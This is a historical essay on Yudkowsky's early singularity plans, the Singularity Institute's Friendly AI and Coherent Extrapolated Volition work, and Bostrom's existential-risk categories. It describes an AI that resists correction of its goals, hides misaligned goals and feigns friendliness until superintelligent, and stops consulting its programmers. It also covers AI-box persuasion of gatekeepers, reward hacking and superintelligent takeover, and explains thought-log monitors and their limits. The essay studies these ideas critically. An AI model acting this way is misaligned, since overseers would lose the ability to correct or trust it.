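Yudkowsky expected the final stage to go very fast. He saw no reason for a self-improving machine to stop near the human level, because evolution had reached that level by a completely different process. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, which he cited for the details, he argued that an AI would perceive computer code as directly as people perceive objects, so it would write better programs than its makers and thereby become more intelligent. This is Good's argument applied to programming, and it has the same gap, because better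 code need not bring a proportionate gain in intelligence.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: The next 100 months*, had already described the day he hoped for. On 8 January 2008 the world's spare computing capacity goes to the Singularity Institute, as it goes to some charity every month. At nine in the morning, Eastern time, the seed AI begins to rewrite itself. By ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and by eleven its first assembler is copying itself through the atmosphere. The singularity arrives everywhere at two in the afternoon, before anyone has time to panic. The Plan kept the basement laboratory but replaced the donated capacity with a supercomputer, rented quietly for a few days, because the public network would have tempted regulators. The assemblers would spread unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

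### Money, publicity and the law

A non-profit would pay for all this. Yudkowsky guessed that $1,000 to $12,000 would establish it legally, that $100,000 to $1 million would support one or two projects, and that $100 million to $1 billion should definitely be enough to reach the singularity. He rejected venture capital because investors would insist on keeping the code secret and having products to sell, and building a company first would take too long. He hoped instead for money from rich donors in Silicon Valley.

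Yudkowsky dreaded a board of directors that would lose its nerve when the AI was ready, or demand built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. So he wanted contracts that let the engineers leave with the code and start again elsewhere. Asked who should decide how to program the final AI, he answered "Well, me, of course", and then, more seriously, whoever understood it best. He trusted that person not to do anything obviously suicidal. But an engineer can understand a machine thoroughly and still misjudge what it will do once it has redesigned itself. The arrangement also gave nobody else the power to stop a launch.

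Yudkowsky planned to publicize the project in stages, telling programmers and technology millionaires the full story first. He estimated that it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one helpful singularitarian. Campaigning among the general public would begin only when it became unavoidable, and he preferred to finish before the subject reached politics. He ruled out deception. An introductory article could omit frightening details, but a reader who later learned everything must not feel deceived. For example, a writer who expected AI to rebuild the solar system could stay vague about it, but could not promise a few clever humans making scientific discoveries. This rule protected readers from false statements, but it did not ensure that people who would have objected to the plan heard of it in time.

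Yudkowsky doubted that the United States would pass a complete and enforceable ban on AI research, but he prepared for lesser restrictions. Developers would keep copies of their work in several countries and could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned the research outright, the project might continue in secret, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. His willingness to work in secret supports his claim that bans drive research into hiding.

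### The institute replaces the plan

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000. In its tax filings, the institute gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Five weeks after the founding, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete.

Yudkowsky wrote in a note at the top of *The Plan to Singularity* that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might need fewer resources. A private team would design it in three stages. The institute did not intend to develop it as open source, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected. The institute still began developing Flare, the programming language from the old strategy, in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, and cancelled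 it in 2003.

The change kept the reason for hurrying but removed the part of the plan that other people could have checked. Aicore would have had to work for paying users years before anyone attempted a seed AI, and outsiders could have read its code. A private team could go straight to the final stage, relying only on its own judgment of how close it was.

### The race argument

Yudkowsky had given that reason most fully on the Extropians' list in March 1999, in a thread called *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most. His most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought his own project might succeed as early as 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. Uploading would come too late to help, in 2025 at the earliest and more realistically in 2040. He also told Burkhead that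 enhancing human intelligence would take too long, because any major improvement would have to start in infancy.

He defended the gloomy figure by pointing out that no "mysterious protective field" saves people from their own mistakes, so if a 1 per cent chance of destruction is obviously possible, 70 or 95 per cent might be too. This shows that a high figure is possible but gives no reason to prefer 70 per cent to 10.

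The argument reduces to a product. If humanity cannot survive a nanotechnological war, then

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(good outcome if it does).

Working faster raises the first factor, so if nothing the builders do affects the second, it always raises the product, whether the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent or 5 per cent. This is why Yudkowsky could write that people should create a superhuman AI as fast as possible "almost regardless" of whether such machines were likely to be hostile.

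The calculation changes if careful work can improve the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the war is equally likely to start in any of the twelve years from 2003 to 2014. An AI finished at the start of 2005 then has a 10 in 12 chance of coming before the war, while one finished at the start of 2010 has a 5 in 12 chance. The table compares a fixed 50 per cent chance of a good outcome with a chance that five more years of work would raise from 40 to 90 per cent.

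| AI finished | P(AI comes first) | Survival if the chance of a good outcome is fixed at 50% | Survival if it rises from 40% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2005 | 83% | 42% | 33% |
| Start of 2010 | 42% | 21% | 38% |

Waiting halves the odds of survival if the builders' chance of success is fixed, but is slightly better than hurrying in the case where that chance improves. The five-year delay halves the first factor, so waiting is better only if it more than doubles the second, the chance of success. If builders who hurry already have a 60 per cent chance, no amount of further work can double it, and hurrying is again better. The choice therefore depends on how much the extra work improves the outcome, which Yudkowsky had not estimated.

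Nonsuppression also lowers the calculated chance of survival. If a treaty could delay the war by five years, an AI finished in 2010 would have an 83 per cent chance of coming first and, in the improving case, a 90 per cent chance of turning out well, raising the chance of survival to 75 per cent. Yudkowsky believed that no such restriction could work. If he was right, only the speed of AI development could be adjusted.

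He treated the second factor as fixed because he expected sufficiently intelligent minds to agree. Later in the thread he told Lee Daniel Crocker that neither of them would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth from any starting point. If every sufficiently intelligent mind arrives at the same morality, the builders of an AI cannot change its morality, and care spent on its goals is wasted. In the same message he acknowledged that other people would have to consider whether a superhuman mind might stay sensitive to its initial conditions. In the surviving version of the Principles he recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". In 2001 he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would resemble human kindness.

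In the Plan, Yudkowsky did want the later versions of Aicore to have a safe and fairly complete goal system in case one of them took off unexpectedly. But he based the 2010 deadline on his fears about nanotechnology and didn't calculate how long a safe goal system would take to build. The institute, now called MIRI, eventually judged the second factor so low that it called for a halt.

A list member who signed himself den Otter disputed the assumption that a war would kill everyone. He thought Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underrated superintelligence. If people could survive the war, the formula needs another term: the chance that nanotechology comes first, multiplied by the chance of surviving it. Then, even if rushing to build AI doesn't change the odds of surviving either technology, it helps only if people are more likely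 to survive the AI than the war. Den Otter thought they were more likely to survive the war. He proposed moving to Mars while research on uploading continued, and delaying the singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superhuman himself.

Yudkowsky replied that a Mars colony was impractical and that den Otter's strategy was self-defeating. He argued that if only the first person to become superhuman could be safe, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and no individual's chance of winning could exceed one in a hundred. That is a good answer to the hope of personal escape, but it does not address the objection about the relative dangers, because a group could accept that its members share one fate and still decide that AI is the larger threat. Yudkowsky did not accept that a world with neither danger could last. Two weeks later he told Burkhead that the only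 realistic stable states were a singularity and a destroyed planet.

### The dates

At the time, some Extropians distrusted the dates. In an October 2000 thread headed *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, one participant called it foolish to say that an intelligence explosion would happen before any given year, since it might come in 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow.

Nobody fought a war with nanotechnology in 2003 or by 2015. The institute did not produce a seed AI in 2005, 2006, 2008 or 2010, and nobody else had built one by the end of 2020. Survival alone is weak evidence against the 30 per cent estimate, because a species with a 30 per cent chance of surviving sometimes does, and if it had not, nobody would be left to check. The absence of assemblers is much better evidence. Nobody managed to build self-copying weapons, so humanity did not narrowly escape them.

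AI therefore never had to race that kind of nanotechnology. The first factor in the product was close to one however fast the institute worked, so hurrying would have gained almost nothing, and any loss of care would have lowered the second factor. Yudkowsky could not have known this in 1999, but he built the plan around the least certain of his estimates. Members of the old list still argue about AI, which he had expected to come second. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and the futurist Anders Sandberg had recently met online to debate AI's possible futures.

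## Friendly AI: the Singularity Institute changes its aim

From 2000 the Singularity Institute said its purpose was to build a "Friendly" AI, but at first Yudkowsky treated Friendliness as insurance. He still expected any superintelligence to work out the right morality for itself. By May 2004 the institute had put benevolence first. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, the institute announced that it would not begin a project that could pose a major existential risk (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) until somebody had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity (Emerson, 2004).

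### The belief Yudkowsky gave up

Most of the evidence about this change comes from blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about his younger self. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he admitted that he was reconstructing his old argument from memory and found his early writings too painful to reread. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) supports the outline of his later account. In it he recalled a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality that he had made at sixteen, and wrote that he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, which was his age when he founded the institute.

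In the 2008 version, his argument of 1997 had four steps:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero and no action is better than any other. That case cannot affect a decision, so people should act as if life has a meaning.
3. Humans have argued about the meaning for 2,500 years without settling it, so they need a superintelligence to find it.
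4. Anyone who predicts that the machine will exterminate humanity must think either that extermination is right or that nothing is right. If nothing is right, building the machine isn't wrong.

The second step is a calculation of expected value. If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, then

value of an action = *p* × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect any comparison. But the zero is a mistake, because people prefer to stay alive even if no morality binds every possible mind. Suppose *p* is 90 per cent and that, if life has a meaning, building a superintelligence at once is worth 100 and waiting is worth 80. With a zero in the other case, building is worth 90 and waiting 72. But if building leads to extinction whenever life has no meaning, and people count their own extinction as −1,000, then building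 is worth 90 − 100, or −10, which is far less than waiting.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* traces the error to Yudkowsky's earlier idea of "should" as a force that moves any mind able to understand it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that people use "right" to mean an argument able to move any mind.

Two imaginary machines show the problem with that assumption. The first predicts the results of its possible actions extremely well, ranks the actions, and takes the highest-ranked one. The second is an exact copy with one added step that reverses the ranking. It predicts and plans just as well, but it pursues whatever the first machine avoids. Greater intelligence would not lead it to remove the extra step, because it would judge the removal by the reversed ranking and reject it. The example shows that a superintelligence *can* lack human morality, which is enough to undermine the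 old plan because that plan relied on every superintelligence having it. It doesn't show that malevolent machines are likely.

### A fallback for the donors

Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000, when, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he noticed that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a motive to back a rival project, and he found the idea of fighting over the singularity unbearably stupid. He thought especially of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and probably wanted to live. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret helping him, so he set out to design a fallback morality for the AI, in case superintelligences did not find one themselves.

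He considered this a small fix to a sound plan. By his own account, the work changed his mind, because it was the first time he had to describe a morality in terms a programmer could use.

Having a fallback also let Yudkowsky doubt the old theory a little at a time. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described how he could admit a 10 per cent chance of having been wrong, then 20 per cent, without ever facing the whole mistake at once. He dropped the open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. Looking back, he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's main document from the period, fits this account. Its chapter on policy marks both regulation and relinquishment (giving up a dangerous technology) with a minus sign.

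*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the end of the process to 2003. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening*, posted on 25 September 2008, he recognised his mistakes when he imagined an "optimization process", a system that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Those outcomes need not be moral, so the builders' care could change the chance of a good result. He had treated that chance as fixed when he argued for speed in 1999.

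### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky published the nearly 280-page *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. He defined Friendliness by behaviour, meaning that an AI that makes plans in the real world should benefit humans and not harm them, however much it later improves. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long run. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could constrain an AI by force.

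The design separates supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because they lead to a supergoal. For example, a commuter opens the car door to get in, and gets in to drive to work. If the car keys are missing and the commuter takes the train, there is no reason to open the car door. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, taking an action is worth 14.81 more than not taking it, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. A subgoal's value changes when the prediction changes. A commercial AI might fulfil its users' requests because it predicts that doing so is Friendly, and then learn to make an exception for requests from Saddam Hussein.

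Supergoals do not correct themselves in this way. Suppose that an AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3 because they chose it badly. The AI judges the two futures by its current goals. A future AI will pursue all three goals if it refuses the change and only two if it agrees, so it refuses, even without an instinct for self-preservation.

Yudkowsky's solution, which he called "external reference semantics", was to treat supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. An AI built this way aims at something outside itself, and its current description of that target may be wrong. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The remaining uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers.

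He illustrated this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The consequences of that mistake depend on the design:

1. If goals are correct by definition, the AI ignores the programmer's protests, because changing its goal would mean fewer copies.
2. If the programmers add a higher goal of satisfying them, the AI gives up the copies and plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.
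3. If the AI treats its goals as valid only because of what a sane programmer meant by them, it accepts the correction. Unfortunately, it has already transformed the Midwest.
4. If the AI has also learned that it sometimes misreads its goals, and that a ten-second delay costs less than the Midwest, it asks first. It then becomes more likely to ask next time.

Elsewhere in the document, Yudkowsky calculated how much a programmer's answer should change the AI's mind, and his figures also fit this case. If the AI begins 90 per cent confident that making copies is Friendly, then out of 100,000 possible worlds, copying is Friendly in 90,000 and unfriendly in 10,000. Programmers in his example make few mistakes, so they condemn copying in only 9 of the worlds where it is Friendly, but in 9,000 of those where it is unfriendly. Once the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of those 9,009 worlds,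 and the probability that copying is unfriendly rises from 10 to 99.9 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence in copying rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment on mistakes. A programmer who was silent only through inattention would therefore still make the AI more confident in copying.

The AI trusts these answers because the programmers have typed that they know what Friendliness is, and it assumes they would not have typed this if it were false. Yudkowsky conceded that this circularity was "both irreducible and real" but did not consider it fatal.

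Another weakness is that an AI that is confident enough has little reason to consult its programmers. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, asking them raises the AI's chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 90 per cent. An AI that is already 99.9 per cent sure has almost nothing to gain by asking, and it will trust itself over its programmers if it thinks they are wrong more than one time in a thousand. Yudkowsky might have welcomed this in a machine whose confidence was justified, since he wanted a perfect Friendly AI to act well even if all its programmers were mistaken. But if its confidence is misplaced, the programmers have lost their means of correcting it.

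Yudkowsky still held part of his old belief. He hoped that a well-designed system would arrive at "*the* Friendly AI", the same result whichever team had started it. But he now thought the team had to supply some correct moral content before the machine could find the rest.

### Machines that hide their goals

Yudkowsky also considered an AI whose goals had gone wrong without anyone noticing. If it understood people well enough, it would probably realise that its goals conflicted with the programmers' goals, and it would pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. Inspecting its current state would not help if it had already disguised its goals.

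Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder". If the hardware is entirely deterministic and engineers record every input with its exact timing, they can later reconstruct the AI's state at any moment and search for when it first thought of hiding its intentions. To avoid detection, the AI would have to deceive every inspection tool invented later, as well as those in use at the time. But checking an AI's whole history would take as much computing as the AI had used since its creation, and the inspectors would have to build their tools without its help. Yudkowsky did not expect the institute to be able to afford a flight recorder from the start.

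His less demanding version was a system that would summarise the AI's thoughts in readable form and write them to a log nobody could alter. It would work only if the wish to deceive was visible at the level the log recorded, a human could recognise it, and it reached the log before the AI could disguise it. The AI would also have to cooperate in building the system before anything went wrong.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

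*Creating Friendly AI* explained how a machine might correct its goals, but not what the correct goal was. Yudkowsky offered an answer in a May 2004 paper, which he first called *Collective Volition*. He began with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend would not simply act on Fred's decision and hand over box A, because his "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

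Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to work out the volition of humankind and act on the parts where people's volitions agree. It would have to predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Each condition changes the prediction:

- *Knew more* corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's belief about the box.
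- *Thought faster* adds the conclusions people would reach with more time or greater intelligence.
- *Were more the people we wished we were* removes desires that people reject in themselves. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the machine does not count the murder as part of his volition.
- *Had grown up farther together* includes the effect people have on one another, since someone who reasoned alone in a padded cell might become a different person.

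The machine would start with everyone then alive, about six billion people. It would include later generations and chimpanzees only if the existing population would want this, according to its extrapolated wishes.

Yudkowsky used three measures of how far to trust a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when somebody would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Coherence means strong agreement, without strong opposition, among many people whose wishes on the matter are neither muddled nor widely spread. It differs from a majority vote because a firm preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

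He also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today, the machine should not make everyone eat cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. If the results were too chaotic, it would leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

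### Why the proposal was not a blueprint

Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning a way of asking humanity what sort of machine or system it would want. That machine or system could then completely replace the procedure. In June 2004, he told a mailing list that the collective volition would be the same function that decided about the AI's own code, not an external thing for a separate AI to satisfy.

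He considered parts of the paper obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused the starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and rules suited to such a world could damage the procedure. For instance, if every change required a compromise between all of humanity's wishes, people might never be able to remove a bad rule about compromise. He left the correction in the published text and added that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes him as considering it obsolete almost immediately. That is accurate for the rules about coherence, but he kept the idea of referring the decision to humanity. In the later post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still considered himself barred from programming his own picture of a good future into an AI.

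The paper also lacked a technical method. Yudkowsky described what he wanted the machine to do, but warned readers that building it required mathematics he had not included. He thought choosing a good task for the AI was easier than finding a goal that would not wipe out the species, and that people argued about the task because it was more fun. On the institute's mailing list, he charged members to speculate about what the extrapolated volition would contain, at $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. Members could point out problems for free.

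### Objections to extrapolating humanity

Many of the objections concerned whose values would count. In one section of the paper, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could build a safe superintelligence and were honestly afraid of making a moral mistake. Neither they nor an atheist American would want the other side's principles programmed into such a machine. Yudkowsky argued that if each side had to give advice the other could accept, both would settle on including everybody. The argument persuades only builders who already accept that they might be wrong, and he admitted he did not know whether two such projects would agree.

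Including everybody could still lead to cruelty. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that, even after extrapolation, 80 per cent of people would be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Christian Rovner, a volunteer at the institute, told him that this made him uncomfortable, though he could not say why. Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner thought of some rights as independent of anybody's vote. But he argued that the AI could learn about such rights only from people, and that writing them in beforehand would amount to taking over the world. He added that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Rovner later explained that he was uncomfortable because the procedure could coerce individuals.

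Another suggestion was to fulfill each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good result but a bad starting point, because a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but an individual one could never revise its rules about who counts as an individual. For example, it might work only from a baby's present mind and help the baby become a superintelligent infant instead of an adult.

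He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to protect against a terrible outcome. The judge would look at the predicted result and approve or veto it. He doubted whether anyone could do the job well, because a judge could recognise a planet covered in paper clips as a failure but might be unable to tell moral progress from a malfunction. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000, for example, might have vetoed it because interracial marriage appalled him.

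Values might also fail to converge. The proposed response was to stop the machine safely. This would protect people from that machine but leave them without an answer while other builders kept working. Yudkowsky was prepared to try again from a different starting point, such as an idealised human with a push towards altruism, but thought more than three attempts would be incompetent. He accepted that different starting procedures might each lead to a stable result, and that the programmers' choice could then have an enormous influence on the future.

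LessWrong Wiki quotes Yudkowsky's remark that computing such a thing would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". In the paper he applied those words only to an ordinary program written with ordinary skills, and he expected to teach the task to a generally intelligent AI. That AI would have to exist, and be safe enough to teach, before it had the goal that was supposed to make it safe in the long run. Another danger was that a detailed enough model of a person would itself be a person. Yudkowsky hoped that the machine could predict humanity as a whole without modelling anyone so closely. It might predict with 99 per cent confidence, for example, that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposition. He did not know whether banning models that detailed would bias the results, and asked readers to raise the question again in a year.

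Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a different objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He considered the proposal clearer than the institute's earlier work, which had used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, but he thought it still discounted politics before the singularity. Yudkowsky's reply to the al-Qaeda case assumes cautious, reasonable programmers, and it offers no way to stop a government or company that simply wants to win.

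### The institute's work, 2000 to 2005

Much of this argument took place on SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology people can contemplate calmly. Unlike his Singularitarian list, SL4 was open to discussion of superintelligence and existential risk as subjects in their own right.

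Yudkowsky also ran "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Timelines records that Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. Three conversations with volunteers can't establish how often trained guards would give in, but they count against the claim that a gatekeeper can always just say no, since even a human persuader succeeded.

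The institute published its *Guidelines on Friendly AI* for other projects on 14 June 2001, the day before *Creating Friendly AI*. The guidelines recommended features that developers might need to add soon so that their systems could accept a fuller Friendliness design later. *Creating Friendly AI*, the longer document, opened with praise from Ben Goertzel and Eric Drexler, though Goertzel later became a critic of the institute's approach. The institute also continued to work on Flare, the programming language from its earlier plan, until 2003.

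The institute had a tiny staff and budget. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that it needed an executive director and good programmers. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov became advocacy director a month later. In the May bulletin, Emerson described the theory of seed AI as close to completion and the theory of Friendliness as far from finished. The future programming team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

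Emerson also listed the gifts for March and April 2004, which came to about $9,000. Two large donors had given $8,200 between them, two others $400, and five regular donors paid $280 a month. In his old plan, Yudkowsky had wanted at least $100,000 for a project. Emerson was now looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for him, and one had pledged $2,000. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, the investor Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000.

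The new policy is harder to judge because the institute was short of money. It could not have paid for a serious attempt at a seed AI in 2004, so it gave up little by promising to wait. The policy also let it start recruiting programmers immediately, and Emerson still wrote about wanting to "accelerate the singularity".

### Problems that lasted and designs that did not

The institute never built the Friendly seed AI. By 2004 Emerson was already describing *Creating Friendly AI* as an informal precursor to a formal theory. No working system was ever based on external reference semantics. Nobody has implemented Coherent Extrapolated Volition either, although philosophers and AI researchers still discuss it as an account of what a superintelligence should aim for.

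Researchers kept working on several of the problems after the designs were dropped. They later used the name "corrigibility" for the problem in the G1, G2 and G3 example, that a machine has reason to resist changes to its goals. The 2004 paper also discussed how a system could keep its goal while rewriting itself. According to Timelines, the institute, by then called MIRI, was still holding workshops in 2015 on a version of that problem known as "Vingean reflection", which concerns how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

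Yudkowsky had also warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and that one trained with a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. Both AIs would have learned exactly what their training rewarded. His proposed remedies required an AI that already understood what its programmers meant, and he had no such AI to test them on.

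## The World Transhumanist Association: public policy and the study of existential risk

In early 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) for transhumanists of every political view. Bostrom later wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they also wanted a "more mature and academically respectable" movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. The association had email lists, an annual conference called TransVision, and a scholarly online journal, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

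James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, became the association's secretary after a meeting with Bostrom in 2001. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) described European transhumanists as much less attached to free markets than the American Extropians. He quoted one who was pleased to have heard a "bleeding heart humanist socialist" at a 1999 conference, because people like that made for better discussions than those on the Extropians' list. Hughes dated the association's founding to 1997 and the first drafts of its documents to 1999. But Bostrom had already sent the Extropians a link to one of those documents on 8 April 1998, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998).

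The founders let the Extropians take part. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) lists 22 authors for the original text, including Max More, Tom Morrow and den Otter, who argued with Yudkowsky about nanotechnology a year later. The Extropy Institute affiliated with the association after what Hughes called a "tense initial reception". The association, staffed entirely by volunteers, had 1,500 basic members in 2002 and about 3,000, in more than 100 countries, a few years later.

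### The Declaration and the FAQ

In his email, Bostrom defined transhumanism as the view that people "can and should" use technology to overcome their biological limitations. The Declaration claimed only that people have a moral right to do so if they wish.

The early version of the Transhumanist Declaration had seven points and did not mention superintelligence or the singularity, on which members disagreed. According to the fifth point, it would be tragic if needless bans prevented the benefits of technology, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. Hughes contrasted this with the Extropians, who he said generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. He exaggerated, since Yudkowsky had warned their mailing list in 1999 that humanity would probably not survive, but no Extropian manifesto contained such a warning.

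The seventh point advocated the well-being of every sentient being, including humans, animals, artificial intellects and possible extraterrestrials. By this standard, a machine that can suffer matters morally, whatever it is made of. The point includes no test for whether a machine can suffer, and no guidance on what to do when the machine's interests conflict with those of humans.

The association's list of frequently asked questions, the FAQ, went further into politics. Bostrom produced the first version, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. According to the World Transhumanist Association, Yudkowsky helped to edit version 2.0, and Bostrom (2003) published version 2.1 under the association's name. Hughes quoted several answers from the early editions:

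- If enhancement makes the rich more intelligent and richer still, a society that objects should redistribute wealth, for example by having social security pay for genetic enhancements, and should not ban the technology.
- Peace, international cooperation and respect for human rights would make it less likely that anyone misuses dangerous technologies.
- Stable democracies and the rule of law, ideally extended to the whole world, could help to protect humans from posthumans (people whom technology has enhanced far beyond present human limits).
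- People should overcome racism and "speciesism" now, because the human species may later branch out in several directions.

The advice on law and democracy suits beings whose abilities are close to those of humans, because a constitution protects people only from those whom courts and police can restrain. Courts and police could not restrain a superintelligence of the kind Vinge described. In his history of the movement, Bostrom wrote that building a superintelligence that could destroy humanity could count as a crime against humanity if done without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features.

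The association's board adopted the current eight-point Declaration in March 2009. It calls the reduction of existential risks an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding, and it extends moral concern to "any future artificial intellects". Online copies of some older documents now include this text, so readers can easily mistake it for the founders' wording. The term "existential risk" came from a paper Bostrom published four years after the association's founding.

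### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from the theft of a car but not from a fatal crash. A recession and a genocide differ in the same way for a whole country. Thinning of the ozone layer is a global harm that humanity can endure. An existential risk is a global harm from which there is no recovery, because it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

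Bostrom argued that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. They learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and nuclear plant failures by suffering them and then changing their habits, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, and future generations, who would benefit most, cannot contribute. He complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

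He named his four categories partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

| Category | Meaning | Examples without AI | Examples with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Nanotechnological weapons, nuclear war, an engineered virus | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | Humans survive but never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress | None in the main list |
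| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives, but only a narrow and poor version of it | A repressive world regime | A superintelligence enforces faulty goals, or the private values of its owners |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Conquest by aliens | Machine minds and uploads that do nothing but productive work displace all others |

Bostrom ranked the "bangs", his term for sudden disasters, roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. In his example, a superintelligence's makers mistakenly promote a subgoal to a supergoal. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, the machine turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom referred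 readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and thanked Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's funder, for comments.

Flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where the machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals. In another shriek, the first superintelligence works as intended, but the small group that controls it chooses its goals and imposes its own values on everyone. Solving the technical problem of control would therefore not be enough. Bostrom thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely. He suspected that people overrate dangers that make good stories and underrate dull ones, such as everyone dying without warning.

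The whimper in the table comes from an argument about competition. Machine minds and uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans. Minds that spent time on play, or anything else that earns nothing, would lose ground to minds that only worked, and the winners might not be conscious. A society could tax the minds that only worked to protect the rest, but it would then lose to a society that did not. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level of decision-making, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

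He considered it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called the figure his subjective opinion and did not calculate it from the separate risks.

The classification also depends on the transhumanist premise that remaining human for ever would be a loss. A world in which billions of people live well for ever without becoming posthuman would count as a crunch, the same category as the ruin of civilisation. Someone who rejects this premise would call that world safe and might welcome a permanent ban on dangerous research. Bostrom could not welcome such a ban, because a permanent halt is an existential disaster under his definition. (He also raised the harm that delay would do to people now alive, an argument he developed later.) The definition could be kept without the premise, since "potential" may refer to something other than posthumanity, but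 Bostrom's examples would then have to be reclassified.

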